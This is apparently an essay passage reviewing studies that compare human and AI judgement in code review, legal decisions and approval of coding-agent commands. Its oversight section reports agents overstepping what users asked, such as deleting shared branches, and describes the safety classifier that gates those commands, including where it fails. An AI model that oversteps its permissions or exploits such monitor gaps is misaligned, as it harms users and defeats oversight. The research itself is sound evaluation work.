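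Cognition has a commercial interest in the results. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes the company's own coding model with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1. The same model scored 23.9% on version 2.0 and came sixth of the eight models Cognition compared, so the new version does not seem designed to favour it. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a similar benchmark of 100 tasks with blockers, on which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also lead. For nearly half of those tasks, the grader had to classify lazy, adversarial and alternative solutions correctly before release.

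FrontierCode shows that a grader can apply a maintainer's priorities once the maintainer has written them down for a particular task. The 150 tasks in the first version took at least 6,000 hours of work, at 40 hours each. An AI judge that follows those written priorities hasn't necessarily learned how the maintainer would judge the next change.

### What AI reviewers comment on by themselves

AI code reviewers, which comment on proposed changes without a list from the maintainer, are a better test of that. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) collected 234 comments by human reviewers on 184 proposed changes and used a model to turn each comment into a test that the original code failed. Four AI tools then reviewed the same changes, and a coding agent revised the code based on each tool's comments. If the revised code passed the test, the tool had presumably raised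 the human reviewer's concern clearly enough for the agent to fix it.

OpenAI's Codex succeeded on 20.1% of the tests and Anthropic's Claude Code on 32.1%, with the other two tools in between. Together the four tools covered 41.5%. In one case, the code limited some names to 200 characters, and the human reviewer wanted a type of field with no limit. Claude Code noticed the same limit but suggested raising it to 400 or documenting it, so the revised code failed.

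Two annotators examined 92 of the tools' other comments, on six of the changes, and considered 84% useful. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT raised only 10% of the quality improvements that human reviewers had suggested, but about 40% of its additional points were meaningful. In *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), eight models reviewed changes with little surrounding code and found 15% to 31% of the problems that people had raised.

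A human reviewer wouldn't necessarily score 100% on any of these measures. Zhang and colleagues list human reviewers at 100% only because they discarded any comment that didn't lead their coding agent to a passing solution. A second maintainer might also miss most of what the first noticed.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence about priorities because it draws on reviews from real projects. It covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. More than 95% of the AI comments pointed out a defect or proposed an improvement to the code. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments tried to understand it, for example by asking why the author had removed something.

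Developers adopted 56.5% of the specific code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI tools. But the AI tools made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so each group contributed about 14,500 adopted changes. Developers did not adopt the other 73,000 or so AI suggestions.

The adoption rates probably exaggerate the difference in quality between human and AI suggestions. Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. Of these, 28.7% were wrong, but in 24.0% of cases the developer had fixed the code in a different way, so the AI may well have found a real problem. People and AI tools also reviewed different code, and a developer has more reason to accept a suggestion from a maintainer who can refuse to merge the change.

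Developers adopted human suggestions most often, 75.8% of the time, when reviewers passed on knowledge of the project, such as the new name of a class or a local convention. AI tools rarely made such suggestions. The reviewers had expectations that the models lacked, but these came from years of working on the project and may not require a different kind of judgement. A tool with access to past decisions might learn many of them. More material alone may not be enough, since all eight of Kumar's models did worse when given more information about the surrounding code.

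AI judges also have trouble with the more basic question of whether code works. Li had three of them read fixes by 35 coding agents for 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Among fixes that had failed the tests, the judges accepted more of those written by stronger agents. A follow-up with eight versions of another agent found the same pattern. Better agents probably make mistakes that look more like correct code, so an unchanged judge may become less reliable as agents improve.

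### People and models looking for faulty tests

A strict test may reject a good solution because it requires a detail that the instructions never mentioned, while a test that checks too little lets an incomplete solution pass. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how AI agents and engineers looked for such faults in SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks and is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified.

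An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own opinions before seeing the AI analysis.

| | AI agents with a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
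| Tasks whose main fault was a test that checks too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often found several faults in the same task. The two groups differed most on tests that check too little, which engineers chose as the main fault more than twice as often as the agents did. METR's maintainers exposed the same weakness when they rejected fixes that passed the tests but didn't solve the problem. To notice it, a reviewer has to work out what a complete solution would need and see that the tests don't check for all of it. A test that is too strict leaves clearer evidence, because good solutions fail it.

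OpenAI considers the agents' labels conservative, but its audit can't establish which side was right about the disputed tasks. It also can't show how many faults both sides missed, because the engineers never reviewed the 445 tasks the filter had cleared. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends using it. The best models had scored 80.3%, so if that estimate is right, they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

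## Federal judges and language models deciding the same legal cases

Lawyers disagree about whether a judge is wrong to depart from the letter of the law, whereas anyone would agree that a code fix is wrong if it leaves the problem unsolved. Formalists believe that judges should apply the relevant rules and precedents (earlier rulings on the same question) whatever the result. Legal realists point out that judges also respond to fairness, policy and the people in the case, and some think the law is better for it. Two judges can therefore agree on what the law says but reach different verdicts because they have different priorities.

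Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, have twice tested language models, each time on a case that other researchers had already given to American federal judges.

### A war-crimes appeal in four versions

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 federal judges 55 minutes to affirm or reverse a conviction in an appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior commander of aiding crimes against civilians by supporting the army that committed them. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes.

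The researchers varied the defendant and the precedent. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, while others read about Borislav Vuković, who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Some received a precedent in which specific direction was unnecessary, which favoured affirming, and others received one in which it was required, which favoured reversing. A defendant's later remorse has no obvious bearing on what the prosecution must prove, so a formalist should respond only to the precedent.

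Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 91 students from elite American law schools. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, then ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. Their study first appeared as a working paper in January 2025. The differences it gives between the groups imply these rates of affirming:

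| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Affirming | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | Affirming | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Overall, 93% of the judges affirmed the unsympathetic defendant's conviction and 56% affirmed the sympathetic defendant's, a gap of 37 points. (Spamann and Klöhn's original paper puts the difference at 45 percent.) Precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, although law professors in a survey had expected it to matter more than the defendant. In contrast, the students and GPT-4o followed precedent to some extent and treated the two defendants about the same.

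GPT-4o was not consistently formalist. When precedent favoured reversing the conviction, it still affirmed in 38 of 50 runs, more often than the students did, which suggests a general lean towards upholding convictions. It also worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, because the full documents exceeded its input limit. A summary that puts the main ruling first might make a precedent more influential than it would be in a long document. Memory of the real case can't explain GPT-4o's verdicts, since the real tribunal reversed the conviction.

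A few votes could considerably change the judges' results. The published figures imply that only ten judges saw the sympathetic defendant with a precedent for affirming, and that six of them reversed. This was the condition in which the judges differed most from GPT-4o. Three judges voted to reverse although their written reasons pointed to affirming. There seem to have been only eight reversals in all, seven of them for the sympathetic defendant. If those three votes are among the eight, changing them to affirm would shrink the gap in reversal rates between the defendants from 37 percentage points to between 18 and 31.

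The weak effect of precedent is better established. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reports no precedent effect among 299 judges from seven countries. But the precedents in the original experiment were persuasive rather than binding, so judges could lawfully disregard them.

None of the three groups mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so the judges' explanations are a poor guide to what influenced them. Precedent appeared in 99% of GPT-4o's explanations, compared with 61% of the judges' and 63% of the students'. Policy, such as how the ruling might affect future behaviour, appeared in 63% of the students' explanations, 16% of the judges' and none of GPT-4o's. The students were therefore less purely formalist than their votes suggest.

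### Prompting the model to decide as judges do

Posner and Saran tried several ways to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They first asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It predicted 18 votes to affirm in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, and the average gap between its affirmance rates and the judges' rose from 21 to 23 percentage points.

They next told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. The average gap fell to 18 points, but this was because GPT-4o stopped responding to precedent. It still treated the two defendants alike. In one opinion, it wrote that Horvat's reconciliation work might "evoke some degree of sympathy" but did not negate his guilt. Telling the model to consider remorse made no significant difference either.

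Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*. In it, five fictional judges with different philosophies decide the case of trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. They asked the model to predict how each judge would rule on the war-crimes appeal. In other prompts, they asked it to evaluate the lower court's decision or to imagine that it was a subject in a social science experiment. Posner and Saran report in their 2025 working paper that these efforts had "no success".

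One possible reason is that models learn law largely from what Posner calls the "official story", the reasoning that judges publish. If sympathy sways judges but never appears in their opinions, a model can't learn its influence by reading them. Posner and Saran also suspect that developers have trained the models to respect the rule of law. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. The judges' four rates are also a poor benchmark. Each comes from six to ten people, so a model that matched them closely would partly be matching chance variation.

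A much larger study, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict judges' decisions, made them somewhat less formalist, but they remained far more rigid than people. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, whereas people weighed the two against each other.

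### Which state's law governs a car accident

The second experiment used an ordinary lawsuit because war crimes are far from a federal judge's usual work. In *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. Beatrice Parker is severely injured while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. The court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would get the full amount, but Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000.

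Half of the versions place the court in Wyoming, which has a strict rule of applying the law of the state where the accident happened. The others place it in South Dakota, which has a flexible standard that favours the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The accident always happened in one of the two states while both friends lived in the other. Klerman and Spamann counted the accident state's law as correct under the Wyoming rule and the home state's law as correct under the South Dakota standard. They also varied which friend was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer, for a total of eight versions.

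Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 the same materials 25 times for each version. It chose the "correct" law in all 200 runs, compared with 52% of the judges. The published percentages allow the judges' choices to be worked out as follows:

| Court | Accident | Friends' home | "Correct" law | Judges who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas, with the cap | 3 of 5 |
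| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas, with the cap | 6 of 23 |

The judges' 52% is low partly because 48 of the 61 worked under the South Dakota standard, where they did worse. GPT-5 had equal numbers of runs in all eight versions. Weighting the versions equally for the judges too raises their figure to 61%, which is the fairer comparison but still far below 100%.

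Klerman and Spamann's results were public before Posner and Saran ran their test, so GPT-5 might have learned the expected answers in training. Posner and Saran repeatedly asked it to identify the source of the materials. It couldn't, and several times it named the legal scholar Cass Sunstein instead. This is only modest evidence that it hadn't learned the answers, because a model can learn an answer without being able to identify its source. However, the materials include both sides' arguments and the legal texts they cite, so a capable model wouldn't need to have seen the study to reach the expected answers. GPT-5 also still scored 100% when told that it was in an experiment and to consider sympathy directly.

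Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, GPT-4o 90%, OpenAI's o4-mini 79% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75%. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout each scored 50%, slightly below the judges' 52%.

### Departures from the law as mistakes

The simplest interpretation of both experiments is that the judges made more mistakes than the models. Posner and Saran report that judges in the car-accident case sometimes misidentified the state where the plaintiff lived, which is an error under any theory of judging. Three of the 13 judges under the Wyoming rule chose the wrong law even though the rule leaves little room for interpretation.

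The evidence that irrelevant sympathy biases judges is weaker. The effect appeared among the 31 judges in the war-crimes experiment but not among the 61 in the car-accident experiment. Sympathy might matter more when judges decide whether a man is guilty of war crimes than when they decide whose law sets the damages. But chance may also explain much of the first result.

The experiment's conditions probably made the judges look worse than they are. They had less than an hour, the parties weren't real, and no higher court would review a careless ruling. A language model doesn't get tired or run short of time on a task of this size, and it has no more at stake in a real case than in a simulated one. A simulation may also weaken a judge's sympathy, since nobody will really go to prison or be denied compensation, so it doesn't bias every result in the same direction.

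Still, these are among the better experiments. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that only fairly realistic studies with real judges are likely to reveal how judges behave in court. They find the influence of law "puzzlingly weak" in the few such studies that test it directly. If that is true of real courts, outcomes depend less on the case and more on the judge than people assume.

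### Departures from the law as discretion

The other reading is that the judges were using discretion, some of which was scored as error. The South Dakota standard lists several relevant facts, including where the injury happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. An official comment adds that a shared home state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship, but it doesn't require judges to choose that state. One judge chose Kansas because the car rental, the accident and Parker's treatment all took place there, and called the argument from the friends' shared home "trivial".

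Posner and Saran doubt that such a ruling is wrong. If both answers are defensible under the standard, the 26 South Dakota judges who chose the accident state weren't necessarily wrong, and only the Wyoming cases have a clear answer. The judges got about 77% of those right, a figure Klerman and Spamann (2024) also report. GPT-5 still did better, but the gap falls from 48 points to 23, and the smaller gap is based on 13 judges.

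The judges' choices also show signs of a shared priority. Under the South Dakota standard, they chose Nebraska law in 16 of 25 cases when the friends lived in Nebraska and in 17 of 23 when the accident happened there. The facts that were supposed to decide the question made little difference, and judges chose the law of the state without a cap about two thirds of the time either way. Across both courts, 31% of judges applied the cap, but 46% would have done so if all had given the "correct" answer. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her damages. Klerman and Spamann similarly describe some bias towards the plaintiff in a summary that Lutzi (2023) published on a law blog, but also a tendency to fall back on the law of the state where the accident happened. The statistical evidence that judges leaned against the cap is borderline.

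Many other judges share this objection. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on such damages. The Kansas court struck down this one in 2019, a year or two after the experiment. That ruling lends some support to the judges who avoided the cap, but it doesn't show that they decided the case correctly. The Kansas court ruled that the cap violated the right to a jury trial, whereas the judges in the experiment only had to decide which state's law applied, whatever its merits.

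The judges also rarely mentioned the cap in their written opinions. When a judge openly argues that a law is unjust, the losing side can challenge the argument and a higher court can accept or reject it. But if the judge presents the result as a routine reading of the South Dakota standard, nobody can tell whether it came from a considered view of justice or a mistake about where the plaintiff lived. Judges who defend discretion as a way to improve the law therefore need to exercise it openly.

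Posner's main argument for discretion is that law students also apply the law rigidly. He asked an audience in April 2026, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The argument assumes that experience teaches judges when to depart from the law. Experience might equally make them overconfident in their first impressions, and the comparison can't distinguish between these effects. Even the judges' decisions in the war-crimes case are hard to describe as wisdom. For the sympathetic defendant, five of six judges affirmed when precedent favoured reversing, but only four of ten affirmed when it favoured affirming. Deliberate mercy doesn't explain why judges would affirm more often when precedent favoured reversing, but chance easily could.

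Posner and Saran are reluctant to let a formalist AI decide even simple cases. They had Claude draft a summary of their first study, and Claude suggested in it that AI could help where strict application of the rules is desirable. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* includes this summary with an inserted note by Posner and Saran that they doubt there are many such cases.

### One model in place of many judges

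As Posner and Saran accept, GPT-5's 200 decisions are more like one person answering the same question 200 times than 200 judges each answering it once. Their statistics can show that GPT-5 is stable on this case, but not how AI judges in general would decide. The human decisions vary because 61 judges with different careers and convictions made them. Each judge decided only one version of the case, so the experiments can't show how consistent any individual judge is.

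Variation between judges is a problem for the people in a lawsuit. Parker might receive $250,000 or $750,000 depending on who hears her case. A single model would remove that variation, but it would also repeat any misreading in every court that used it, much as the AI judge of short stories applied the same preferences to every pair. GPT-4.1, for example, chose the friends' home state every time, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one. A Wyoming court would not have found this error by testing the model for consistency.

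Courts also cannot assume that models will be consistent when a question changes form. *Silicon Formalism* cites an experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some models gave unstable answers to as many as half of a set of legal disputes, even when the wording was identical. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) also found that models' interpretations of legal language were unstable and differed from people's. GPT-5's perfect record suggests progress over the older models in the first experiment, but it covers only eight versions of one lawsuit.

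Disagreement between human judges can also be useful, because it shows higher courts where the law is unclear. A split like the one among the 48 judges who applied the South Dakota standard would give an appeals court good reason to clarify that standard. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all 100 of its South Dakota runs, so its verdicts alone would not show that the standard can support a different answer. Posner wants people to decide close cases for a related reason: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

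## People and a classifier approving an AI agent's commands

The federal judges had most of an hour for a single case, whereas a programmer who supervises an AI coding agent may have to approve or reject dozens or even hundreds of commands a day, often in the middle of other work. A wrong approval can permanently delete data.

### Permission prompts and the classifier

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code runs commands on the programmer's computer, for example to search files, run tests, install software or send finished code to a shared server. In manual mode, the agent stops before a command that could do harm and shows the command in a permission prompt, where the user can allow or refuse it. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

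Most of those commands were probably safe, but Anthropic also blames approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they must approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the approval prompts turned off.

Auto mode leaves the decision to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks actions. Actions that only read files run without a check. For riskier ones, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, then applies more than twenty rules against things like destroying data or sending it to outsiders. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision.

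The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, and only the commands it blocks go to the second, where the model reasons before deciding. In tests on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and the two together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the two together missed 17%.

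When the classifier blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Terminal sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment that compared the classifier with people.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving the command did no damage.

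The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and that testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. The other figures follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
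| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person kept as a backup is there to catch commands the classifier misses. The testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it caught (15%). Adding a tester to the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%).

This is mainly because the testers refused so few commands of any kind. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, still raising the total only to 90.5%. They caught six, which suggests that some commands were hard for both to recognise. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If the 116 misses came from a few commands shown to many testers, the 5% may reflect those commands more than it reflects people in general.

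The post also gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, which matters because an evaluator that refused every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. The earlier figure of 0.4% makes it unlikely that the classifier did well just by blocking many commands, but that figure comes from an older version and different work.

### The decline of vigilance

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

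Psychologists have studied this kind of decline since the Second World War. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, describes how British airborne radar operators searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more signals the longer they watched, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and Norman Mackworth built the Clock Test, a simulated display on which a pointer moved in steady steps and occasionally made a double step. Over a two-hour session, people's accuracy in spotting the double steps fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly. Many later experiments have found a similar decline.

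Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a warning to read every prompt carefully may do little good.

Researchers still disagree about what changes during a long watch. People may become worse at telling signals from other events, want more certainty before reporting one, or stop looking. False alarms also tend to fall over time, which fits the second and third explanations. For permission prompts, the third seems most likely, because the text of a dangerous command is as legible on the fiftieth prompt as on the first to anyone who reads it.

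Declining vigilance can explain only a small part of the testers' result, though. They missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on, so the decline accounts for at most another 12 percentage points. People in vigilance experiments usually have much higher detection rates at the start. In one set of results in the review, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. Fatigue may not fully explain the testers' drop in detection from 17% to 5% either. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous command appeared, and testers who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

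### Missing what is rare

People are also more likely to miss things that seldom occur. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes as stubborn. The effect can be much larger for extremely rare targets. Players of an airport-screening game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

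In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on searches where targets appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

A person who has approved a hundred harmless commands reasonably expects the next one to be harmless too, and will nearly always be right. But this expectation removes their reason to read the command, and reading it is the only way to find a harmful one.

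It follows that the better an agent behaves, the larger the share of its bad commands its supervisor will miss. Passi and Singh, drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, similarly argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones. The reliable agent is still safer, but less of that safety comes from its supervisor. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, which is 3.5 misses per 100 images. When only 1% of images contained a target, they missed 30% of them, which is 0.3 misses per 100 images.

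Like fatigue, rarity doesn't fully explain the testers' result, since people in the 2005 experiment still found 70% of the rarest targets. But those people only had to search, and they knew what they were looking for. The testers had come to do coding work, and the prompts interrupted it, as they do for real users. Some testers may also have trusted the agent's choice of command, and some may not have understood the command. Asking them afterwards whether it was dangerous would have separated those who hadn't read it from those who couldn't recognise the danger, but Anthropic doesn't report doing this.

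### Skimming or badly chosen questions

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before starting work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

The two percentages are weak evidence by themselves. Refusing 3% of commands would be exactly right if 3% of them were unwanted. A plan also contains many decisions. If it had 16 steps and a user would object to each with a probability of 3%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one objection would be

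1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

The same level of attention could therefore produce both figures. People also reject plans for reasons other than danger, such as preferring another approach, so a rejected plan often reflects a difference in priorities.

Developers' own reports provide better evidence of skimming. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges.

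Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always take the same care when approving its actions. Of the 203 developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Approving without close review was more common among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who hadn't (43%). People who use agents more may both hear about more problems and approve more casually, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

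Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in the code, were less likely to wave through four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. This supports the other explanation for the gap between plans and prompts, that prompts often give people too little information to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) rates plans and diffs as the most informative things that agents ask people to approve, and a raw one-line command as the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that the burden of review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had allowed all actions in advance, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command instead of what the command would do to the user's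 files.

Two experiments tested how well people do with more informative prompts. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. One group saw only a short description. Another saw the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done, and a third saw the same information organised around the consequences of approving. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, described in plain language. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

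| Experiment and prompt | Unwanted requests | Stopped | Wanted requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 6 of 12 | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, organised evidence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |
| Yan, plain language | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |

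Hossain and colleagues' experiment suggests that more information improves detection. The full log raised detection by 22.5 percentage points over the short description. Organising the evidence seemed to add another 8 points, but with only 20 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. More informative prompts also took longer to judge. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 39 with the log and 33 with the organised evidence, so a hundred prompts with organised evidence would take nearly an hour.

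The differences between experiments are harder to interpret. Even with a short description, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped three times the share of unsafe requests that Anthropic's testers did. But unlike in real use, their only job was to review requests, and half of the requests were unsafe. These experiments show how well people can catch unsafe requests when they are looking for them, while Anthropic's is closer to showing how many they catch when their attention is elsewhere.

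People in Yan's study were also no stricter when they saw fewer prompts. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and people decided only on the ten it flagged. The model flagged all seven unwanted actions, but people then approved 46% of them, compared with 40% in the group that decided on all 18. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so this doesn't rule out fatigue in longer sessions. It does show that people can override a model's correct flags when they make the final decision.

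Asking people to set rules in advance didn't help either. A third group set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

Some of those approvals weren't really mistakes. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. In the group that decided on every action, 88% approved the call, while only 21% let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call raises that group's detection rate from about 60% to 68%.

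### Anthropic's interest and the testers' lack of one

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits if customers let agents run longer without interruption. It used an outside vendor, and its overlap figures are detailed enough to check, but nobody else has repeated the experiment. In a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

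The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they had less reason to read a command than a developer whose own work is on the machine. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The 13.6% could therefore be too low or too high for real users, though it would have to be far too low for people to match the classifier.

Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a company's live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

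This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions were flagged. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, with six seriously harmful ones in each. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto sessions would be seriously harmful, even though both modes were equally safe.

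The grader is also a model, and AI judges often share mistakes, so it may overlook the same harmful actions that the classifier allowed. Auto mode would then look safer than it is. Having people grade a sample of the sessions would help to check this, but Anthropic doesn't report doing so.

### When the danger depends on what the user meant

The experiment used clearly dangerous commands, which are probably the easiest kind for a classifier. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined among its 52 real cases, however, the classifier recognised that the action was risky but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The 17% miss rate also comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

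*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios and found that it missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. Ji, Li and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate to the kind of work tested and don't consider the two results contradictory. No people took the test, so it can't show whether a user would have done better.

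An attentive user might catch mistakes that a classifier misses, because the user knows what they meant and the classifier has to infer this from the messages. In one incident from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a project's code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The user's knowledge had little chance to matter in Anthropic's experiment, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and the commands were dangerous whatever the testers had intended.

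Anthropic advises users to keep carefully reviewing changes to high-stakes systems themselves rather than rely on auto mode. But people don't necessarily review more carefully when the stakes are high. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical or medical harm, said they approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers.

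## Teachers correcting marks they believe an AI gave

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested how well teachers correct a wrong mark, and whether it matters who they think gave it. Like reviewers in many other jobs, such as those checking a diagnosis, the teachers started from a finished verdict and decided whether to change it. An AI agent's permission prompt is different because it shows the proposed command without an opinion on whether it is safe.

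### One wrong mark under two labels

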